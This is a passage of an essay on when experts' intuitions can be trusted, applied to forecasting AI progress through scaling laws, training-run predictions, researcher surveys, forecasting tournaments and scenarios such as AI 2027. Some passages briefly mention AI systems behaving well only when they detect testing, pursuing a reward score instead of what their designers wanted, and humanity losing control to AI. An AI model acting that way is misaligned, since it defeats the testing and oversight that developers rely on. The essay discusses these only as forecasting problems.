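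Adapting is easier when the old response visibly fails. Every candidate master in chess found the shorter checkmate once the familiar one was impossible. While the familiar one still worked, they had no sign that they should look for another. Laureiro-Martínez and Brusoni (2021), in *Cognitive flexibility and adaptive decision-making*, argue that managers adapt by knowing when to rely on habit and when to deliberate. But a manager whose habits still produce acceptable results may see no reason to deliberate.

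How well experts adapt to change depends partly on how finely they distinguish between cases. Bilalić and colleagues think the strongest chess players have stored more detailed patterns, so they notice small differences that make an unusual move possible. They cite a study in which expert bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context in which they encountered the problem. Only one senior expert solved the version that confused the others.

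Pressure may make experts less willing to depart from what they know. Hatano and Inagaki asked students to translate a letter and told some that they would be evaluated. Those students spent more time using their dictionaries but did less to clarify passages whose meaning they had to infer. Trinh (2019), in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, similarly proposes that pressure to perform affects experts' flexibility, and that humility and a desire to learn can help.

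### Fires in modern houses

Houses now burn and collapse differently from those in which the officers in Klein's first study learned to fight fires. Much modern furniture contains synthetic foam and fabric, which burn faster than wood, cotton and wool. Many houses also have lightweight engineered floor beams, which fail sooner in a fire than solid timber.

Engineers at Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety-testing organisation, burned living rooms with older and modern furnishings and measured the time to flashover, when nearly everything in a room ignites at once. The modern rooms took less than five minutes, while the older ones took about half an hour. A fire crew arriving ten minutes after a fire started would have about twenty minutes before flashover in the older room, but in the modern room flashover could have happened five minutes before they arrived.

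A lack of smoke also became a less reliable sign of a small fire. The captain at the laundry-chute fire took it to mean that the fire was in its early stages. But when the engineers burned closed houses, the fires used up so much oxygen that the smoke leaking out decreased or even stopped. A commander who mistook this for a small fire and opened the front door would let in fresh air, and the fire could flash over within minutes.

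A commander who had learned only that little smoke means little fire would be misled. But the physics of fire had not changed, so one who understood how fires use air could suspect that this fire was short of air. The engineers tested rooms and houses, not commanders, so we can't tell from their results how often experienced officers made the mistake or whether newer ones did any better.

### Changes of method in AI research

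AI researchers have been through at least three comparable changes since about 2010. Before then, people who wrote image recognition programs put much of their skill into designing features for the program to measure, such as edges and textures. In 2012 a deep neural network, which learns its own features from examples, won a major image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Skill at designing features soon lost most of its value, but testing programs on images they had not trained on remained as useful as ever.

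Neural networks were an old idea that researchers had set aside because earlier computers were too slow and data too scarce to train large ones well. Like the chess specialists who rejected a plan, they were right at the time, but some kept rejecting neural networks after computers had become fast enough and data plentiful enough.

Towards the end of the decade, researchers turned to large-scale pretraining, which produces a single model adaptable to many tasks. Much of what they knew about training neural networks still applied, but they could often no longer assume that each task needed its own model and a large set of labelled examples.

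The latest change is towards reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, and towards agents, which use tools to carry out many steps. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised a model's score on a difficult mathematics contest from about 16% to over 70%, without any worked solutions to copy. Anyone who judged the model's potential by its score after pretraining would have badly underestimated it.

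Knowledge of pretraining may also carry over poorly to the later stages of training. The language model in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) made useful forecasts only during pretraining, though researchers might do better. Some older habits still help. The strongest humans in Jaffe and Sherburn's study measured how much identical runs vary, which was good practice long before deep learning.

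Lessons about AI tools may go out of date even faster. A developer in METR's first trial could have correctly concluded that AI was slowing her down, but a year later that conclusion might well have been wrong.

Through all three changes, knowledge of how to test a method seems to have stayed useful longer than knowledge of which method will work. This is an interpretation of the history, and measuring it would require scoring researchers' predictions before and after each change.

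### Whether living through change helps

The historian Thomas Kuhn wrote that the people who invent a new scientific paradigm have almost always been very young or new to the field. This is weaker evidence for entrenchment than it seems, because a field whose researchers are mostly young will get most of its breakthroughs from young people even if age makes no difference.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind the 2012 network, is one exception. He was 64 and had worked on neural networks for decades. We can't tell from one success whether he understood something his critics missed or was as entrenched as they were, but in the method that turned out to work.

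A researcher who has lived through several changes could have learned from them. If she has seen a rejected method succeed once computers became faster, she has reason to ask why other methods failed and whether those reasons still hold. Hatano and Inagaki expect an adaptive expert to have this causal knowledge, and it might have helped the chess specialists too.

She is much less likely to have learned when the next change will come or what it will be. She has seen only three changes, which differed in many ways, while a chess player learns from thousands of games. Researchers who failed to adapt may also have left the field, so the veterans who remain may overestimate how well experience prepares people for change.

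The number of years someone has worked on AI is weak evidence for or against trusting her intuition. Asking her why a pattern she relies on should hold, and what would make it fail, is more informative. Researchers could test how useful such answers are by recording them now from both veterans and newcomers, then comparing the two groups after the next change in AI methods.

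## Which questions about AI give researchers usable feedback

Few professionals are equally good at everything their job involves. Nurses, physicians and auditors are examples, since they appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and consider it the norm in professional work. They add that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends.

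Klein was thinking of experts who always do the same task but sometimes meet an unfamiliar case, such as a physician whose patient has a disease she has never seen. She may well notice that something doesn't fit. Kahneman was thinking of experts who apply their knowledge to a different task, such as a financial analyst who moves from judging a company's products to judging its shares. The analyst gets no similar warning.

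AI researchers can be in either position. An engineer who has trained many small models is in the physician's position when she trains one ten times as large. She is in the analyst's position when a journalist asks her when machines will do most human work, because the answer also depends on wages, laws and customers, which she hasn't learned about by training models. *Forecasting (with) AI* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who warns against assuming that an expert in nuclear engineering or artificial intelligence is also an expert in reasoning about human extinction.

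### An argument with two premises

Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest an argument against trusting anyone's intuition about advanced AI:

1. Intuition becomes skilled only where cues are valid and people get enough feedback to learn them.
2. Questions about advanced AI offer neither valid cues nor feedback.
3. Therefore nobody's intuition about these questions is skilled.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reached a similar conclusion about one such question, the date when machines will match human thinking. They called predicting this date "simply not suited for good expert performance".

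If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it applies only to intuition. A forecaster could still reach an answer by calculation or reasoning, and an unskilled intuition may be right by luck.

The evidence from chess, medicine and weather forecasting supports the first premise. But good conditions don't guarantee skill. Wen and colleagues tested experts in a field with quick numerical results, yet as a group the experts couldn't tell which of two methods had worked better. They often preferred the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse one. Perhaps they learned this preference from published papers, in which the complicated new method usually wins.

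The second premise is weaker because it lumps very different questions together. The table rates six of them by rough judgment.

| Question | Valid cues | Speed and clarity of feedback | Past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this training run fail? | Weak until shortly before the failure | Hours to months; clear | Thousands |
| What loss will a larger model reach? | Strong | Days to months; a precise number | Thousands of small runs, few very large ones |
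| What will a benchmark show next year? | Good for some benchmarks, poor for others | A year; clear | Hundreds of benchmarks |
| When will AI do most human work? | Unknown | Perhaps decades; unclear even then | None |
| Will AI research feed on itself? | Some for single steps, unknown for the whole process | Days or weeks for single steps; slow and unclear for the whole | Many single steps, no complete process |
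| Will very capable systems pursue unintended goals? | Some in current systems, which may not carry over | Quick for current systems; perhaps too late for very capable ones | Many tests of current systems, none of very capable ones |

Researchers clearly get usable feedback when they predict the loss of a larger model, but they get almost none when they predict when AI will do most human work.

### Watching a training run

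Engineers train a language model by showing it text and adjusting it to predict what comes next. They watch its loss, a measure of its errors, fall over hours or months. Training looks like an excellent place to develop intuition because engineers find out whether each run succeeded, and a large laboratory does many runs.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* gave language models and curve-fitting programs the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth loss curves, Claude Opus 5's error was typically about 35% of the error from assuming that the curve would stay flat. It was 57% on the noisier curves from reinforcement learning and 69% on runs that individual users had posted online. The posted runs were harder largely because their owners had kept poorer records, with about 7 readings for every 59 in the better logs.

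Failures were much harder to predict. The researchers compared 100 runs that failed with 200 similar ones that didn't. When the failure was 2% of the run's planned length away, the best language models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the failure was 10% away, language models did so 61% to 67% of the time.

The researchers also tried using these forecasts as an alarm. When they allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose method caught 41% of the failures. If 10 runs in 100 failed, this method would catch about four of them and raise 18 false alarms, so an engineer who stopped every flagged run would mostly stop healthy ones. The tests didn't include people, and an experienced engineer may notice signs that aren't in the log. But if a run shows no early signs of failure, even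 quick, clear feedback can't teach her to predict it.

Records of similar runs improved these forecasts the most. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol also saw the complete curves of three related runs, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. Letting models work through the files with programming tools and a literature search cost up to 18 times as much and changed the results little.

### Scaling laws

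Engineers have a much better guide to the final loss of a healthy run. A scaling law is a formula, usually fitted to small models, that predicts how the loss falls as models grow. The most common version is:

loss = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from earlier runs. A run needs computing power proportional to N × D. If researchers choose the best N and D for the computing power they have, the part of the loss above E is proportional to that computing power raised to the power −ab/(a + b).

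Suppose a and b are both 0.3, which makes that exponent −0.15. Suppose also that a small model has a loss of 2.7, of which E accounts for 1.7. With 300 times the computing power, the remaining 1.0 shrinks to 300^−0.15, or about 0.43, and the loss falls to 2.13. A researcher who had estimated the exponent as −0.17 would predict a loss of 2.08, about 2% too low.

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, registered a forecast over a gap of this size before training its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 300 times less computing power than the training run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. This is one success, reported by the developers, but few forecasters in any field can test their predictions so precisely.

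Such a forecast comes mostly from the formula, so an accurate result doesn't prove that the engineer has good intuition. The formula can help train intuition, though. When a training run's loss ends well above the predicted line, the engineer knows that something is wrong and can look for the cause. A scaling law gives the engineer a normal case to compare with from the start, whereas a fire captain needs years to learn how a normal fire behaves.

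Scaling laws have also misled people. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI concluded that, as computing power grows, models should grow much faster than the amount of training text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind concluded that both should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) says the earlier advice led developers to train their first large models on too little text. The field had precise measurements and still took two years to correct a basic rule. One reason may be that developers could see from each run how good their model was, but not how good a smaller model trained on more text would have been.

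Lourie and colleagues also found that too little testing can hide a scaling law. A training run's result depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. When they tried only four combinations of settings for each model size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations, the law was clear but predicted larger models poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. A researcher who stopped at four might reasonably have concluded that losses are unpredictable.

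Even a formula that fits its data well becomes less reliable the further it predicts beyond that data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the DeepMind team's formula fitted the team's full set of results well. But when it was fitted only to smaller runs, its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in computing power grew.

### From loss to abilities

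Most people care about what a model can do, not about its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests of ability, such as answering questions about a passage. On only 18 of them (39%) did scores improve smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse, varied too much to predict or showed no trend. Sudden jumps are especially hard to forecast from small models, which all score close to chance.

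The pattern of scores also depended on details of method. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean trend in another's. The two groups had used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices. A researcher could therefore learn a dependable pattern in her own laboratory and wrongly expect it to hold in another.

Part of the trouble may be that the loss is an average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss over a whole text hides changes that matter for particular tasks. If a model gets better at arithmetic and slightly worse at rhyme, its average loss may hardly change.

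Lourie, Hu and Cho think better techniques might make such scores more predictable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same text. So once one model has reached a certain loss, researchers know roughly what to expect from similar models that reach it, but this doesn't help them predict abilities at a loss that no model has reached yet.

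Next year's best score on a benchmark also depends on things that no scaling law covers, such as how much companies spend and whether someone finds a new training method. But forecasters find out after a year whether they were right, and although that is slow, they have many benchmarks to practise on. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) drew on 724 leaderboards. Forecasters would still learn less from hundreds of forecasts made in the same year than from hundreds made at different times, because a single new method may raise most of the scores together.

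### Questions that have no outcomes yet

Nobody has seen AI do most human work, so nobody has had a chance to learn what the years before it look like. So far, only predictions of early dates have been tested. Someone who predicted in 2015 that AI would do most human work by 2025 was wrong, but someone who predicted 2060 may have to wait until then to find out.

Human-level AI is also hard to define. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, says that a fellow forecaster knows of at least five definitions. He adds that technology can replace an activity without automating it, as portable music players did with concerts. *Forecasting (with) AI* reports that AI experts expect machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people long before they expect all occupations to be automatable. The two descriptions mean nearly the same thing,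 and the wording should matter much less if the experts were recognizing a familiar pattern.

It is easier to study whether AI will speed up its own development, because AI systems already do parts of AI research. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* reports on 72 small models, half of them trained with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of the run. Two language models read descriptions of the runs and correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs that differed by this change. Choosing the run that was ahead at the 20% point would have been right in 46% of the pairs.

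Results like these arrive quickly, but each covers only one step of a project. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project runs only about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody has yet seen AI systems build their successors without human researchers, so nobody knows from experience which steps would slow the process.

Researchers can also test whether current systems pursue goals that their designers did not intend. They get answers quickly, but this may be a wicked environment, where feedback is misleading. A system might behave well during a test only because it can tell that it is being tested, and developers who correct every fault they find will be left with the faults that their tests miss.

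Precautions make the feedback even harder to interpret. Sempere notes that a forecast of danger may lead people to reduce the danger. If no harm follows, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the precautions worked, just as the waiter couldn't tell whether his customers were generous or his service was good. And if humanity permanently lost control to AI, it would be too late for anyone to use the feedback.

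### Objections to the argument

The second premise is too sweeping, because researchers can already gather evidence on parts of the long-run questions. A researcher may well develop skilled intuition about how current systems behave. To apply it to far more capable systems, she has to assume that the same cues will keep their meaning, and tests of current systems can't confirm that. She could start by predicting how each new model will differ from the last and checking her predictions. A good record over several generations would be real evidence that her intuition will hold, at least for the next one.

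Skill at short-run forecasting might also carry over to longer periods, since some good habits, such as checking how often similar things have happened before, are useful for both. But Sempere points out that other habits may not carry over. The rule "Things will change more slowly than you think" works well for the next few months but may mislead over the next few decades. A forecaster who has absorbed it without noticing can't easily set it aside.

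A forecaster can even score better in the short run by holding the wrong belief. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year. Until the first one happens, a forecaster who always says 0% will have a better record than one who always says 2%, and there is a 67% chance that 20 years will pass without one. Proven forecasters also disagree with each other about AI. Sempere reports that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected larger changes from AI than the forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute did.

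Many judgments about advanced AI are conclusions of explicit arguments rather than intuitions. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish predictions that rest on arguments or causal models from those that rest on an expert's authority. Anyone can examine an argument, but an expert may have insights that she can't fully put into words, so her listeners have to trust her.

Armstrong and Sotala give the example of the philosopher John Lucas, who argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognize the truth of a statement about itself called its Gödel sentence. They point out that Lucas assumes a real computer program is more like a perfect logician, which knows everything that follows from the rules it is given, than like a human. Someone who doubts this assumption can reject the argument without being a better logician than Lucas.

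Explicit reasoning can work without much feedback, as Tetlock's nuclear experts showed when they forecast 25 years ahead. But they knew what a country needs to build a bomb, while arguments about advanced AI usually include a step that nobody has been able to test. For example, someone might argue that training rewards whatever earns a high score, that a system may therefore learn to pursue the score instead of what its designers wanted, and that a more capable system will pursue the score more effectively. Researchers can test the first two steps on current systems. They have to judge how far the third holds for systems much more capable than people, and that judgment may be an intuition.

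### The same test for everyone

Staff at AI labs see the most large training runs, including unpublished failures, so they have the best chance of developing skilled intuition about the next model. They get much less practice at predicting what employers or governments will do with it. Academics usually see fewer large runs and rely more on published papers, which report successes more often than failures.

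Safety researchers get quick feedback when they test current systems for unintended goals, but their views about far more capable systems go beyond what those tests can show. Sempere notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long warned about advanced AI, failed to predict the rise of large language models, as did observers in general.

A sceptic who feels sure that very capable systems will be harmless has no better feedback than someone who fears they will cause a catastrophe. If only systems far more capable than today's could cause one, both should expect no catastrophe before such systems exist, so the lack of one so far doesn't favour either view. The sceptic can build up a record, like anyone else, by predicting next year's benchmark scores instead.

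Economists know a great deal about how earlier technologies changed work. But none of those technologies could do nearly everything people do, so people could move to other jobs. Economists may therefore have good intuition about a tool that automates part of an occupation, but much less reliable intuition about a machine that leaves few tasks for people.

Superforecasters have proved their skill on scored predictions, which the other groups rarely have to make. Forecasting a benchmark result a year ahead is fairly similar to the forecasting that earned them the title. But they have had no more feedback than anyone else on predicting when AI will do most human work.

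## How expert forecasts of AI progress have fared

Since the 1950s, people have predicted dates for human-level AI, and many of those dates have passed. Forecasters have also made many narrower predictions about AI, and enough of these can now be checked to show what kinds of mistakes forecasters make.

### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala thought the timing of human-level AI was a question unsuited to expert judgment. They based this view partly on a collection of 95 predictions of when it would arrive. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions closely resembled both those of non-experts and older predictions that had already failed.

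The writer Scott Alexander mentions a similar pattern in *Through a Glass Darkly*: Platt's Law, that forecasts always put AI about 30 years away. Thirty years is soon enough to interest an audience, but far enough off that nobody will ask which current research could lead to AI.

Katja Grace, who leads a series of surveys of AI researchers, later found that the result of Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their collection also included only people who had chosen to publish a date, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish one. The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years may therefore partly reflect which predictions get published.

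### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace's group, AI Impacts, reduces that problem by putting the same questions to many researchers who have published at leading conferences. It has run the survey four times, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023. The questions have hardly changed, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. The table gives the median year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%:

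| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 (published September 2026) | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the right-hand column are 56 to 104 years later than those in the middle one. They should be no later, because machines that can do every task can do the tasks that make up any occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Alexander suggests that many respondents had spent their careers on things like computer vision or robot arms and made up an answer on the spot.

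The dates for "every task" have also moved steadily closer. The median fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away at the end of 2024, a drop of 27 years in only eight. A good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because a forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date soon should choose it now. Four medians, mostly from different people, are weak evidence, but they suggest that researchers as a group were slow to recognize how fast the field was moving.

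The latest survey is large but may not be representative. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, about 10% of recipients responded, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Respondents also gave a median chance of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier, but there is no outcome against which to score either estimate.

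### How the early milestones turned out

AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander graded these in 2023, and by his count the researchers surveyed in 2016 had done very well. They had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six. They had expected AI to write a high school history essay in 2023, which it did. The only milestone outside their 90% range was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. They had been nearly sure AI would have done this by then, and it hadn't.

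The researchers surveyed in 2022 saw the same list and did much worse. By the time Alexander graded them, AI had reached nine of the milestones, and the researchers had given eight of these less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Three had happened before the survey. The researchers expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but the judges thought a program had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

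The number of milestones that came early is better evidence than Alexander's point that none of the nine came later than forecast. None of them could have, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and he was writing in 2023. If the researchers' ranges had been accurate, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early, but eight did. One product accounted for five of those eight, so this was closer to one or two large surprises than to eight separate ones.

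The same kind of expert forecast well in 2016 and badly in 2022. Alexander's explanation is that respondents translate how hard a milestone sounds into a number of years from the present. In both years, they put milestones that sounded easy about three years away, moderately hard ones five to ten years away, and very hard ones about fifty. If an event happens in 2023, someone who always says "in six years" will be off by one year if she says it in 2016 and by five if she says it in 2022. The typical forecast date moved three years later between the surveys, about half the shift this habit alone would produce.

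The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order. In 2022 they still expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, and a year later it had not. Such poor discrimination between earlier and later milestones casts doubt on their success in 2016 as well.

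The largest errors later came in mathematics. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2037. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds that in December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, though Todd says that formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds up, the forecast was nearly 28 years too late.

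### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Survey respondents answer quickly and alone, but those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) took part for about four months and discussed their forecasts in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran the tournament in 2022 with 169 people. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that 80 were superforecasters from the Good Judgment Project and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other risks. Participants also wrote out their reasons and had incentives to be both accurate and persuasive.

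The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them had outcomes by mid-2025. Four were about AI. Three concerned scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long passages (QuALITY), and one concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary school students. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

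| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure is the chance of at least that much progress, a calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions, because results would exceed her expectations as often as they fell short. On four independent questions, she would average 24.6% or less about one time in 25, and 9.7% or less about one time in 1,000. But these questions were not independent, since better language models raised all the scores together. Both groups clearly underestimated that improvement, superforecasters more so, but each group's low average may reflect a single mistake.

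Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

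Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

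### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The tournament's organizers hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to believe. Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about anything else. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster expected an AI system that could pass several demanding tests by 2060, while the median expert expected one by 2046. The tests included a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose the system as a machine. If the people with the best short-run records had mostly agreed about the long run, that would have been a reason to take their view more seriously.

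The forecasters who did best on the first 38 questions disagreed about long-run risk as much as anyone else. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. A reader who wants to know how dangerous AI will be by the end of the century therefore can't simply ask the most accurate forecasters.

But 38 questions can't rule out a moderate connection either. Luck affects any forecaster's score, and luck weakens correlations. If chance affects only the accuracy scores, then on average:

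observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the expected correlation between people's scores on two similar sets of questions. Suppose it is 0.25, an invented but plausible figure for so few questions. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would then appear as only 0.15. With 169 people, chance can easily produce or hide a correlation of that size. The participants were also similar in accuracy, which leaves less variation to compare, and only a few of the questions were about AI.

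The long-run forecasts had problems of their own. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. The median superforecaster gave this a 3.8% chance of happening by 2070 but a 3% chance of happening by 2100, which is impossible, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The median AI expert was even less consistent, with 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. These answers came from an unpaid questionnaire that asked about the two dates in different ways, so carelessness explains some of it. Still, people with a settled view of the matter would be less likely to contradict themselves by a factor of three. (Few AI experts took part in the long-run questions, between five and nine in the tournament itself and 23 in the questionnaire.)

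### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that answers new questions every month, so that forecasters build a track record as AI changes. It includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hardest problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. However, a reader pointed out in a comment that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and earlier models had solved three between them. Todd gives the best score at the end of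 2025 as 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems. The experts were surely too pessimistic, but on a test this small, solving a few more or fewer problems can change the score by as much as they expected it to rise over several years.

In another question, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon, as measured by METR, that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. A system with an 80% time horizon of two hours completes about 80% of the software tasks that take a human expert two hours. In April 2026 the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

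The experts' forecasts also imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours multiplies the horizon by about 2.3, and so does going from 3.4 to 8 hours. The median expert expected the first increase to take eight months, but did not expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030. Some experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown. But their forecasts would also show this pattern if they followed the recent trend when asked about this year and relied on a general sense of caution when asked about a later one.

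Experts on the panel disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. If the September 2026 result is confirmed, the optimists will score much better, but only on this one question.

The institute corrected the wording of one of its most quoted findings after readers noticed a mistake. It had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would, among other things, do years of research in days or weeks. But the experts had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. An expert who was certain that 23 panelists in 100 would choose it, and therefore certain that most would not, would have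 given the same answer as one who was very unsure. An estimate of other people's opinions is not necessarily a probability, so it would be a mistake to score the 23% as one.

### Scenarios and personal forecasts

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in early 2025 by five researchers at the AI Futures Project. In it, AI surpasses people across a wide range of intellectual work in 2027. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the researchers graded their forecast in February 2026 and found that AI had advanced at about two-thirds of the pace they had expected. They moved the likely arrival of AI this capable to between 2029 and 2032. Todd, citing the group's August update, puts the pace at 70% to 90% of what they had expected.

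*AI 2027* underestimated revenue, however. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's rate that month was about $65 billion. The scenario was also meant to show the most likely course of events, which its authors thought was faster than the median one. Overall progress somewhat slower than the scenario's is therefore less of a failure than it seems.

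Such a grade also depends on how the graders convert measurements into progress. Three members of the group, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers. A forecaster could predict METR's measurements perfectly and still be badly wrong about when programmers will lose their jobs.

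The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made nearly the opposite mistakes from most forecasters. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she scored her December 2024 predictions for 2025. She had overestimated AI's performance on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after her forecast. But she had underestimated the leading companies' annualized revenue, predicting $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Her starting figure for 2024 may have been too low, which would explain part of the error. For December 2026 she predicted $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

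Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, but by September 2026 it had solved 94%. He says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. He also underrated small gains from a low starting point, since a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may have been too high. He correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by then.

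Prominent people in AI have often predicted too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known public predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. Only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four said that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, surpass any individual human or join the workforce as agents, all by dates that have passed. The site picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and the verdicts are its own judgments.

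Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18. Both judgments can be fair, as the prediction about code shows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, missed his deadline in 2025, but Observer reports that in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's programming tool said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. That is one company's claim about its own work, and it doesn't show how much code AI writes elsewhere. The prediction about radiologists was much further off.

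### Skill or a fortunate bias

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have therefore done better than most since 2024, at least on benchmarks and revenue. But someone who always expects rapid progress, about any technology, will also do well whenever progress is rapid. To tell this kind of bias from skill, we can split a forecaster's errors into two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

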